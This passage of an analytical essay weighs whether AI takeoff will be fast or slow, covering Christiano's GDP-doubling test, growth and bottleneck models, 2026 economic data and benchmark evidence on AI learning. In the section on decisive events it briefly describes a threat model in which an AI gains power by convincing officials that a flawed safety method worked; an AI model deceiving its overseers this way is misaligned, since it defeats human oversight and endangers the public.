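| 3% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 100% | 123 | Fast |

On the slow path, output more than doubles before the final year, so people have already lived through several years of extraordinary growth. On the fast path, the world economy goes from growing about as fast as China did in its boom years to doubling within twelve months. The slow-path economy is larger throughout, and by the end of year 5 its output is 419, compared with 245 on the fast path.

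The cutoff is sharp. If growth in year 4 of the slow path were 38% instead of 45%, output would reach only 199 and the takeoff would count as fast, though hardly anyone living through it could tell the difference. Two forecasters who expect almost the same future can therefore disagree about whether takeoff will be fast or slow.

When growth keeps speeding up, the test compares consecutive doublings. The takeoff is slow if the doubling just before the one-year doubling took four years or less. It is fast if that doubling took longer, which means the doubling time fell by more than a factor of four from one doubling to the next.

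### Precedents in the history of world output

The test can apply to any period of history if the one-year and four-year doublings are replaced with *n*-year and 4*n*-year doublings. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) used this version to find out whether a fast takeoff would be unprecedented. AI Impacts took estimates of world output, mostly by the economist J. Bradford DeLong, and calculated how many years (*n*) the latest doubling had taken at each date. It then checked whether, before that doubling began, output had ever doubled in 4*n* years or less.

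AI Impacts found two fast takeoffs. Output doubled in 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, having probably never before doubled in 24,000 years or less. AI Impacts estimated that a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years at the pace before 10,000 BC. Farming began around 9000 BC, during the 6,000-year doubling.

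The industrial revolution is not on the list. Growth rose enormously, but the rise was spread over enough doublings that none took less than a quarter as long as the fastest one before it. The period after 1300 came closest to qualifying, when output doubled in 300 years. Output had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300, partly because it shrank between 1100 and 1300, but it had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200, so the 300-year doubling did not qualify.

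These cases are weak evidence about AI. Nobody measured output in 4000 BC, and the estimates are too far apart in time to show when growth sped up within those thousands of years. The cases suggest that fast takeoffs have happened before, but the better-documented record since 3000 BC contains none.

### Whether the past trend was already speeding up

Christiano's test compares output only with its own earlier doublings, so it doesn't need a trend line. Deciding whether rapid growth would be a jump above trend does require one, and the answer depends on how much history it covers.

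If the trend is exponential growth of 3% a year, a year in which output doubles puts the world about 22 years ahead of the trend. That is more than twice the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

If growth has been speeding up for ten thousand years, the same doubling could arrive on schedule. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, discusses a model by David Roodman that fits this longer history. Its median projection has world output reaching infinity in 2047. A simplified curve of the same kind makes output in year *t* proportional to

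1 / (2047 − *t*).

On this curve, output grows by 5% in 2026, 10% in 2036, 20% in 2041 and 100% in 2045. A one-year doubling in 2045 would therefore be on trend. A doubling in 2040 could be at most seven years ahead of trend, because the curve passes every level of output by 2047. The hyperbola fitted to the Royal Navy's ships limited the size of jumps in the same way.

The curve also counts as a slow takeoff, since output triples in the four years before 2045. Each doubling on the curve takes half as long as the one before, but a fast takeoff requires the doubling time to fall more than fourfold. A fast takeoff would therefore depart from this accelerating trend as well as from exponential growth.

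Recent growth fits the exponential better, since the world economy is growing by about 3% a year while the simplified curve predicts 5%. Some people conclude that the long acceleration is over and that AI is unlikely to transform the economy soon. Kokotajlo objects that growth would be an effect of advanced AI, so using it to predict AI is like extrapolating global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

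Even centuries later, people can disagree about when growth left its old trend. Commenters on Kokotajlo's essay argued about whether growth around 1700 was already unusual. One compared this to the US economy doubling in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then again in 7. This commenter thought an observer would start to suspect a new era of growth only at the end of the 7-year doubling.

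### When gradual AI progress fails the test

In a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano used a simple model to calculate when gradual AI progress would lead to a fast takeoff. In the model, AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output grows by the same factor every year. The table extends the calculation to several growth factors, with human output rising 3% a year.

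| Yearly growth factor of AI output | AI output compared with human output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output over the previous four years | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 194% | 3.1 times | Slow |
| 3 | 97% | 2.2 times | Slow |
| 4 | 49% | 1.7 times | Fast |
| 10 | 12% | 1.3 times | Fast |

The dividing line is a growth factor of a little above 3 per year for AI output. If AI output triples every year, it nearly matches the human economy before total output first doubles in a year. If it grows tenfold every year, it goes from about an eighth the size of the human economy to larger than the human economy in one year. None of these takeoffs requires a jump in AI, because AI output grows at a constant rate in every row.

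Christiano expected a real takeoff to be slower than this model implies, because people and AI can produce more together than separately, companies need time to build computers and factories, and investment in AI can't keep growing as quickly as it has. But if companies assigned half of their AI to AI research, progress could speed up when AI was equivalent to millions of workers instead of billions.

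In 2018 Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30%. He later raised it to 40% to 50%, with almost all of that probability on scenarios close to the line between fast and slow. In those scenarios, whether the takeoff counts as fast could depend on accounting, especially on how much value people assign to AI research that companies do for themselves and never sell.

### Decisive events before any growth

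Kokotajlo's main objection is that faster growth may come too late to matter. People who plan for AI care most about the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce AI's risks. There is no strong reason to expect that the AI capabilities that would speed up growth are the same ones that would bring about this point, or that the two effects would follow after the same delay.

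Gaining political power may be easier than transforming an economy. AI can replace workers everywhere only if it is cheaper than they are, but a political faction might pay $1 million a day for one brilliant AI adviser. Companies also have to test new products and build factories for them, which can take longer than a war. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival powers might also keep their best AI off the market, in which case it could change the balance of power without adding much to output.

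An AI might not need to seize power. Kokotajlo suggests that it could win by neutralizing the people who would oppose it, for instance by convincing officials that a flawed safety method had worked. Some respected experts would probably already be telling officials the same thing.

Kokotajlo points to European colonization as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world output still seemed to be on its old trend. The industrial revolution began around 1760, and growth picked up strongly only around 1850.

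Christiano's test could also mislead people about how much warning they would get. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, new AI takes years to spread through the economy. By the time a dangerous system appears, people have had plenty of warning from very profitable AI products and some alarming failures. But growth then goes from 3% to 300% a year without stopping at 30%, so the takeoff counts as fast.

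In the opposite scenario, a government takes over a country's main computing centers and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon outmaneuvers its opponents, but it is too expensive to change the economy much. Economic output later doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year, so the takeoff counts as slow, even though the decisive event came with little warning.

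Kokotajlo would instead call a takeoff slow to the extent that small failures come before large ones, many different AI systems and projects share the lead, and people are already alarmed by a rapidly changing world. This definition is closer to what planners need to know. But Kokotajlo admits it lacks precise criteria, and two observers could easily disagree about whether people were alarmed enough.

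In a later review of the essay, Kokotajlo reported that Christiano still expected growth to speed up first, because he thought companies would develop AI products much faster than past products and so have time to deploy each generation before a much better one arrived. Christiano also disputed the colonial precedent. Kokotajlo took that objection seriously and had already warned against relying heavily on historical analogies.

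Kokotajlo convincingly warns against treating normal economic growth as evidence of safety, but his argument doesn't show that the point of no return will come before growth accelerates. That depends partly on how much useful work companies can get from AI before it becomes dangerous.

### The tasks that still need doing

Even very capable AI may add little to output if it does only some of the tasks that go into a product. Suppose AI does, at no cost, the tasks that now take up 20% of all labor, but people still have to do all the others in the same proportions. The workers who did the automated tasks move to the remaining ones, raising their share of labor from 80% to 100%. Output rises by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25, so the gain can't exceed 25%, however fast or cheap AI becomes.

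In general, if the free tasks used to take a share *s* of labor, output can rise by at most a factor of

1 / (1 − *s*).

Doubling output requires *s* to be 50%, and a tenfold increase requires 90%.

Each additional task matters more as fewer remain. Going from 0% to 10% automation raises output by 11%, but going from 80% to 90% doubles it. Steady automation thus makes growth accelerate. If AI takes over 10 percentage points of labor a year, the first one-year doubling comes in the ninth year. Output triples in the four years before that, so the takeoff counts as slow.

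In this model, takeoff is slow if AI needs more than four years to go from doing none of the work to doing all of it, and fast if it needs less, which puts the dividing line at 25 percentage points a year. Tom Davidson's framework for Open Philanthropy measures a similar interval, but only for cognitive tasks. If those make up half of all labor, automating all of them would at most double output until machines could do the physical work too.

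The assumption of fixed proportions is too strict for a whole economy. When software becomes cheap, people can buy more of it and fewer of the things that still need human labor, and companies can redesign their products to avoid the expensive steps. But the model also leaves out some constraints. A laid-off translator can't become an electrician overnight, and extra electricians don't help if there are no transformers for them to install.

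### Models of explosive growth

Models in which AI causes explosive growth usually assume that machines will eventually do nearly all of the remaining work. In today's economy, investment can quickly double the number of machines but not the number of workers. If AI and robots do all the work, investment can double both. A simple formula for the yearly growth rate is then

*i* / *k* − *d*,

where *i* is the share of output that people invest, *k* is how many years equipment takes to produce output worth its own cost, and *d* is the share of equipment that wears out each year. The table assumes that *i* is 25% and *d* is 5%.

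| Time for equipment to produce its own cost | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.3% |
| 1 year | 20% |
| 3 months | 95% |

An economy that recovers the cost of its computers, robots and factories within a year doubles about every four years. To double in one year, it has to recover that cost in slightly less than three months or invest a much larger share of its output. If AI also does research that keeps lowering *k*, growth speeds up, as on Roodman's curve.

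Robin Hanson modeled such a transition in 2001. In his model, AI is expensive at first and does only the tasks at which it has the greatest advantage over people, and output grows at a familiar 4.3% a year. Growth becomes much faster when AI later does most jobs. In models that also include bottlenecks, growth can stay limited even after AI does nearly all tasks.

These results are compatible. Under the bottleneck formula, output has a limit while people still have to do some of the work, but that limit rises without bound as their share of the work approaches zero. Most of the disagreement is about whether that share will get close to zero, and how quickly.

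Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* describes how this disagreement affects forecasts. On a classic fast view, AI spends months improving its own software until it is vastly superhuman, while physical technology changes little. It then makes centuries' worth of physical progress in months or less. On a slower view, AI can't improve itself that quickly until machines also make the chips and everything else it runs on, so the physical economy changes noticeably first. Many skeptics expect no takeoff, and some think AI will merely help the most advanced economies keep growing at 2% a year.

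The post measures takeoff by progress in fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft rather than by economic output, because output brings extra complications, such as how to add up goods whose prices are changing at very different rates.

### Goods that become nearly free

Suppose people spend half their income on goods that AI can make cheaply and half on goods that it can't. Statisticians can measure the change in prices with a fixed basket of goods that initially costs 100. If the price of the AI-made half falls tenfold, the basket costs 55, and the same income buys 1.8 times as much. If the price falls ten-thousandfold, the basket costs slightly over 50, and the same income buys 2.0 times as much. The further thousandfold fall in price could transform people's lives, but it adds only about 10% to measured output.

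Statisticians often update the basket as people's spending changes, which can give a very different answer. If people kept spending half their income on the cheap goods, and so bought far more of them, an index with a continually updated basket would show output rising 3.2-fold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. The same history could then include a four-year doubling on one index but not the other.

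Falling prices can even make an expanding industry seem to shrink. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) note in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If a translation firm cuts its price to a tenth and translates three times as many documents, its revenue falls by 70%. Unless statisticians adjust correctly for the lower price, they will record a 70% fall in output even though output has tripled.

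### Why companies' gains take time to appear

New technology also takes time to spread. An employer needs AI reliable enough for the job, and then has to connect it to the company's systems, which Soto and colleagues say is often costly. Experiments consistently find that AI tools make people more productive at particular tasks. But a programmer who writes code 10% faster doesn't make the company 10% more productive if the code then waits for someone to review it.

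Historically, measured productivity gains from technologies with many uses have come years after the investment. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of US executives, found that adoption was widespread but shallow, and that executives perceived larger gains than the researchers could measure. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at the San Francisco Fed saw a possible parallel with the mid-1990s, when an internet-driven productivity boom had begun but was not yet visible in the data. The parallel is plausible, but the data would look the same at this stage if AI were never to raise productivity much.

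The delay between an AI advance and its effect on output changes the result of the GDP-doubling test only if the delay gets longer or shorter. If every advance takes five years to affect output, growth follows the same path five years later. But if better AI can install itself and retrain the staff, the delay might shrink from five years to one, and several years of advances would reach the economy together. Gradual progress in AI would then produce a sudden rise in output.

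Regulation could have a similar effect. Kokotajlo's essay mentions Yudkowsky's suggestion that rules might keep AI from transforming the economy until AI is powerful enough to get around them. But countries might relax their rules once they saw others growing by 20% or 30% a year. That pressure would exist only if at least one large economy had allowed AI to be used early.

### World output in late 2026

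So far, AI has affected output mainly through the construction of data centers. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate how much higher output was than it would have been without the boom. It estimates that by the third quarter of 2026, data centers had raised US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces) by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% when combined with the rise in the stock market. These are total gains since mid-2024, whereas doubling GDP in four years requires growth of about 19% every year.

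The effect of data center spending on US GDP is small partly because the United States imports most of the equipment. The spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but imports made up about one percentage point of that. Christiano's test uses world output, which includes chips made in other countries, but the US economy is about a quarter of the world's, so the extra spending equals about 0.3% of world output.

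Furman's estimate covers spending on AI and leaves out any productivity gain from using it. Furman sees small signs of such a gain but calls them "debatable and not large". A building boom can raise output even if the AI is useless, but only while the spending lasts. If the boom continued at the level Furman expects for the end of 2026, GDP at the end of 2028 would be about 0.45% higher than without it.

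US productivity has risen above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, but AI probably isn't the main reason. Cakir Melek and Miller (*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, 2026) found that a few industries account for most of the rise and that differences in AI adoption explain little of it. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026) also attribute the rise to factors that predate the spread of generative AI, though they expect large effects later.

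Business adoption is growing faster than output. About 18% of US firms used AI at the end of 2025 (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). A year later, 25.0% of business establishments used it, and 28.2% expected to use it within six months (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). But a company counts as a user whether it automates a department or drafts an occasional email. If AI freed 5% of labor in a quarter of the economy, total output could rise by only about 1.3% under the bottleneck formula.

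AI companies' revenue is the only figure growing at takeoff speed. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $17 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier and more than in the first half of 2026 (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*). In Christiano's simple model, takeoff would be fast if AI output kept growing twelvefold a year.

But one company's revenue is a poor measure of AI output. Some of Anthropic's growth may have come from taking business from rivals, and some of its revenue pays for computing that other companies provide. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also reports slower growth and a return to operating losses.

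Anthropic's revenue is $17 billion a quarter, less than 0.1% of world output. Christiano thought a slow takeoff was very likely if AI revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year before AI became transformative. Anthropic alone would need about four and a half years to reach $10 trillion a year if its revenue tripled annually, or two years if it kept growing twelvefold each year.

Growth to date also limits how soon a slow takeoff could happen. The table shows how fast world output would have to grow after 2026 to double in the four years before a one-year doubling, assuming it grew by 3% a year through 2026.

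| One-year doubling begins at the start of | Average yearly growth needed from 2027 until then |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 83% |
| 2029 | 37% |
| 2030 | 25% |
| 2031 | 19% |

Anyone who expects AI to double world output every year from 2028 is almost certainly predicting a fast takeoff, even if AI improves smoothly until then. Weaker AI would have too little time to double the economy first.

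## The argument that a breakthrough in fluid abstraction would cause a jump

Many people who expect a sudden takeoff don't expect AI to improve smoothly until then. They think today's AI lacks fluid abstraction, the ability to learn new rules from a few examples, and will leap ahead once someone supplies it. The full argument has five premises:

1. Current AI has no general ability to form new abstractions.
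2. It lacks one ingredient rather than many.
3. The missing ingredient will be useful as soon as it works at all, without a long run of weak versions first.
4. Developers can combine it at once with the computing power, knowledge and products they already have.
5. Weak abstraction is what limits AI on valuable tasks.

Some kinds of jump need more of these premises than others.

| Kind of jump | What it needs |
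|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, or capability per unit of compute | Premises 1, 2 and 3 |
| Calendar time | Premises 1 to 4 |
| Success at real work | Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 |
| Economic output | All five, and fast adoption |

Each added premise lowers the chance that the whole argument holds. If someone gives each premise a 70% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, there is a 34% chance that the first three all hold and a 17% chance that all five do.

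### The case for a missing ingredient

Chollet distinguishes skill from the efficiency of acquiring it, which explains how an AI could be impressive and still learn inefficiently. A language model may program well because it has trained on far more code than any person could read, and Chollet's measure would rate it lower for needing so much practice. A system that learned as much from each example as a person does could become good at jobs that have little training data, so one gain in efficiency could raise its skill at many tasks.

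Other prominent researchers doubt that larger language models will be enough. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* names Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. But it notes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

Efficient learning could still arrive gradually. Yudkowsky argues that general intelligence has a threshold, as flight and nuclear explosions do. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he points out that the Wright brothers succeeded by building the first airplane that could fly at all, not by giving the last failed one four times the wingspan.

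His main example is human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase changed fairly little, while the second led to mathematics, spaceships and control of the planet. Making language models larger might likewise bring modest gains in most cases and an enormous gain in one.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects the breakthrough to be a new kind of AI modeled on the brain. The human cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which nobody has yet worked out. With one brain design, people went from living on the savannah to farming and building computers and rockets. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar kind of robot with a few hours of practice and no new research, and Byrnes expects AI with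 such an algorithm to pick up new jobs in the same way.

The new AI would also need very little computing power. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train it from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute that language models needed in 2022. Since the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, that would be roughly 1/600,000 of the compute in the largest runs of 2026. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, this gain equals about five years of progress. Five years is a minimum, because Byrnes expects the new AI to do things that language models never will.

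Byrnes guesses that going from a seemingly irrelevant system to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, assumes millions of person-years for the same gap. On Byrnes's view, takeoff could be sudden even if the AI never improved its own design.

### What current AI lacks after the mathematics of 2026

Supporters of the argument can no longer credibly say, as they could a few years ago, that AI only recombines what people already know. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard math problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that Byrnes had used as an example of a problem no one had solved despite a million-dollar prize.

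AI models have also begun to contribute ideas to AI research. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image-recognition network as quickly as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted an existing solution, for example by shortening the training schedule, but Fable introduced new ideas.

However, mathematics and speed contests are well suited to AI. A proof can be very hard to find but easy to check, so an AI can try thousands of ideas and keep the one that works. Succeeding this way shows that it can produce new abstractions, but not that it can do so from a few examples.

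AI does worse when it can't quickly find out whether an idea is good. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a very small sample, but Owen (2026) also reached a negative answer in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early results from a different test.

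The first premise therefore has to be narrowed to the claim that current AI can form new abstractions, but not reliably when the situation is unfamiliar, practice is limited and feedback is slow or unclear. This version fits the evidence better but gives less reason to expect a jump, because an ability that AI already has in some areas could spread gradually to others.

### Learning a board game from experience

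Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests part of this narrower claim, namely whether AI gets better at an unfamiliar task with practice. Models repeatedly play the opening segment of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card game. The segment takes an experienced person two to four hours. Models get the rulebook and can keep notes between playthroughs. The score is the number of objectives they complete, out of 21, and only the last few playthroughs count.

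Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) initially reported, in July, that models' scores stayed flat over 30 playthroughs, far below an expert's score of 20. Newer models did better than older ones only because they started at a higher level.

The models were weakest at handling "fatigue", which removes cards from a player's deck. A day in the game ends when the deck is empty, so players who take less fatigue have more time to complete objectives.

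| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |

The models also explored too little. The game allows 32 broad types of deck, but each model used a single type in at least half of its practice playthroughs. A guide with an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a later, more detailed guide helped more. So the models had trouble using lessons as well as working them out.

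Scores rose sharply in September. GPT-6 Astra completed every objective in over half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page on one of the benchmark's developers. It succeeded by exploiting one card that bypasses much of the game's strategy. The best human in Epoch's trial also relied on this card, but earlier models had played it without discovering how powerful it was. Epoch then banned the card to test learning in general rather than the discovery of a single trick.

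Much of the gap in scores has now closed. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that, as of December 4, leading models since Astra have averaged above the median human and occasionally matched the best. The human scores come from 13 people who had up to ten playthroughs each.

A model can score high by playing well from the start, so Epoch AI also measures learning directly. It compares a model's score after practice with its score when it gets only two playthroughs in total. In July, the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives from practice in one setting, almost a quarter of the maximum, and other leading models were gaining two or three.

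The remaining gap is in how models accumulate what they learn. An outside audit in July found that they filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions in them. Extending the runs from 10 playthroughs to 18 had little effect, while a person may keep improving for dozens. The auditors thought the setup held the models back, and Epoch AI agrees that it probably doesn't show the most they could learn.

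One board game is also weak evidence about learning in general, especially since the models don't have to discover the rules. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) introduced another test of whether models improve with experience, because they thought no high-quality benchmark for this existed.

### One ingredient or many

In Hanson's view of technology, a single ingredient is unlikely to be decisive. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, many people improve many technologies over decades, and each invention gives later inventors something to build on. Gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railroads, but industrialization did not happen at any single moment. A better method of abstraction could be one more improvement in a similar series.

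In 2018, AI Impacts reviewed reasons to expect a jump near human-level AI. One was the idea that intelligence is essentially one algorithm. Evolution found it fairly quickly, and the mental moves needed to play Go might be most of those needed for other intellectual work. But people have invented many simple things, and large jumps are still rare. AI Impacts would find the argument compelling given strong reasons to think both that intelligence is an unusually simple invention and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

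AI Impacts also doubts that human evolution shows what a better individual brain can do. People may owe much of their success to language and other ways of sharing ideas. A person who grew up without other people's discoveries would not build a spaceship, however good their cortex was at learning.

Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with great profit potential, but thinks the cortex shows that an important discovery remains. People sometimes overlook useful ideas for a long time, as they did with wheels on suitcases and arguably with Bitcoin. The cortex is good evidence that a better learning algorithm is possible, but weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple, because nobody knows how it works.

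Even a simple idea can take a long time to develop. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* guessed that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet getting from that core to today's systems took years of research.

If AI has several weaknesses, removing one may achieve little. *AI as Normal Technology's AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes this point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that resembles the bottleneck formula for economic output. If forming and testing new concepts takes half the time in a research project, doing it a hundred times as fast makes the whole project only about twice as fast.

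Recent tests show that models are uneven at AI research, as we would expect if they had several separate weaknesses. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) measured how much of the gap between a working baseline and a perfect score each of 13 models could close. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, closing an average of 29.7% of the gap over 45 tasks in ten areas. No model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about pre-training, the main stage of building a language model.

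This doesn't rule out a single cause, because the same weakness could hurt performance more in some areas than in others. The scoring may also exaggerate the contrast. A perfect score can mean zero loss, which no model can reach on ordinary text because people's next words are never fully predictable.

### Whether weak versions come first

Christiano's main objection is that anything worth building usually has a slightly worse version that is easier to build and nearly as valuable. If many groups are competing, one of them will build and sell the worse version first. AI with a little fluid abstraction would then be in use before AI with a lot of it.

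Human evolution poses a difficulty for this view. Humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago, which is 1.4% of the time since complex animals became common. The same share of the history of AI, counted from the 1950s, is about one year. Astral Codex Ten makes this comparison and calls it forced, but Christiano still has to explain why humans evolved so fast.

His explanation is that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so small changes could greatly improve those abilities once they began to matter for survival. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to hire a sales department, and whose sales soar as soon as it hires one. AI companies are already looking for useful abilities, so they are unlikely to miss such an easy gain for long.

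Yudkowsky replied that evolution never selected humans for building nuclear plants either. Brains that evolved for making hand axes and outwitting rivals turned out to be general enough for nuclear physics. He accepted that AI might follow a different curve because developers are aiming for generality. But he saw no reason to be confident that an AI with most of a human's generality and a tenth of the impact would come first.

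Byrnes also expects few useful weak versions because a new approach has to outdo existing AI to be useful. It can improve for years without anyone caring, because language models already do everything it can do. By the time it does something new, it may be close to superintelligence. The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic was a sudden jump for a similar reason.

The commenter who mentioned the 30-page guide disagreed, arguing that developers could combine an early version of the new approach with language models, which would blend its effects into the existing trend. The commenter also thought the first useful version would probably be inefficient and need a huge data center, so someone with far more hardware would have used it to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train superintelligence on a gaming card. Byrnes doubts that combining the approach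 with language models would help, because training a system to imitate people might hinder the kind of understanding that makes the new approach better.

Other commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* disagreed about what follows from how the brain evolved. One argument was that evolution works in small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were useful as they appeared. The counterargument was that researchers may not rediscover the parts in the same order. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place, even though inventors developed it from simpler engines that ran.

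The game of Go gives a rough way to quantify the disagreement. The same critic estimated that AlphaZero, a game-playing AI that learned without human examples, gained about 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill for each tenfold increase in compute. For AI that matches top human experts more generally, the critic expected a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. Going from a skilled human (2 standard deviations above the median) to a strongly superhuman level (7.5) requires a gain of 5.5 standard deviations. The table assumes that effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

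| Gain per tenfold compute | Extra compute needed | Time at the usual growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 24 times | 1.2 years |
| 2 standard deviations | 560 times | 2.3 years |
| 1.2 standard deviations | about 38,000 times | 3.9 years |

If the first skilled system fills the largest data centers, the climb could take years. If it fits on one graphics card, as Byrnes expects, a large company may already own enough chips for even the slowest row. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how efficient the approach will be when it first becomes useful.

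The evidence so far favors Christiano's view. On EBR-bench, the gain from practice rose from nothing to two or three objectives, and in one case five, within about three months. That is fast, but these are the kind of weak versions that shouldn't appear if the argument for a jump is right. The evidence doesn't show what would happen with an approach that nobody has found.

Overall progress can also be gradual even if models come to understand each task suddenly, as long as they master different tasks at different times. ARC Prize saw a "binary-like pattern" in its games. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually needs about as many moves as a person.

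### Combining the breakthrough with what already exists

The overhang argument also applies to a new kind of AI, which could spread much faster today than language models did. *Astral Codex Ten's New Paradigms Won't Save You* notes that five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, and that developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain, so a company willing to bet on a new idea could do so quickly.

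Copying alone can't create a jump. A company with one advanced AI can run a great many copies of it, but AI Impacts points out that this is true of all software. A new audio player can reach millions of computers quickly, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can only spread a large improvement that already exists, so this premise supports the argument only if the missing ingredient is already strong enough to be useful when it first appears.

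The two premises are also hard to satisfy together. If the ingredient fits easily into existing language models, weak versions should fit too, and companies would start selling them early. If it requires a completely different design, weak versions may be useless, but developers would lose some of the benefit of existing models, software and training methods. A supporter therefore has to describe an ingredient that is hard to add in part but easy to add in full. The best candidate is probably a new design that can use existing chips and read existing text but does not depend on existing models.

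*New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives another reason to doubt a jump. As long as larger language models keep getting better, companies have little reason to risk a lot of money on something else. If progress stalls, they will spend a few months trying ideas that researchers have already proposed, and then scaling will resume where it stopped. In that case, the breakthrough keeps AI on its old trend instead of moving it above that trend.

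This is plausible for ideas that large companies already know about. It fits Byrnes's scenario less well, because tens of thousands of groups could afford training on one graphics card. A researcher outside the large companies could develop the approach while those companies were still scaling language models.

The date of such a breakthrough is very uncertain. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted *n* years has an *n* / (*n* + *t*) chance of lasting at least *t* more. The transformer is nine years old, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. Byrnes guesses that human-level AI is 5 to 25 years away.

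### Whether abstraction is what limits AI at work

GPT-6 Astra is a partial test of the claim that better abstraction would make AI much more useful. It improved greatly at learning unfamiliar games, but much less elsewhere. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an ECI score of 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. That lead equals less than two months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but scored 164 on the software engineering version, below Fable 5.1's 167.

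Its programming results are uneven as well. Artificial Analysis found that Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 19 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, but scored four points lower on DeepSWE, another programming test. If weak abstraction had been the main limit on all these tasks, the gains should have been more even.

A supporter can reply that games with fixed rules test only a narrow kind of abstraction. A more general kind would let an AI learn an employer's preferences from a few corrections. That might have helped with the newsletter article that Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave up on after about forty comments. Epoch AI makes a similar point about learning on the job, and adds that such learning would make safety testing harder because a model could acquire dangerous abilities after its release.

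This reply is convincing for failures caused by unwritten context, but less so for others. Invented footnotes, for example, don't obviously come from a failure to form new concepts, and learning an employer's style would not by itself make an AI reliable. Fluid abstraction is probably one of the main limits on AI at work, but the argument needs a stronger claim than that.

Even if fluid abstraction is the main limit, competition could reduce the jump in value. AI Impacts imagines guns that become a hundred times as useful when their bullets travel faster than 500 meters per second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but buyers would get little more for their money because the new guns would also cost far more. Companies may similarly pay for slow, expensive AI as soon as it can do a valuable job at all, and lower the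 price later.

But some benefits could still arrive together. A system that replaces a worker has to be good enough at every part of the job, so it will probably be far better than a person at some parts. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which may notice bicycles much better than people do by the time they are safe enough to use everywhere. Companies can offer some of these strengths early as tools, such as navigation for drivers, but not all of them. A human driver can't use the quick reactions of a computer that drives badly, so passengers would benefit from those reactions only when the computer could handle the rest of the driving.

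## ARC-AGI scores from 2024 to 2026 as a test case

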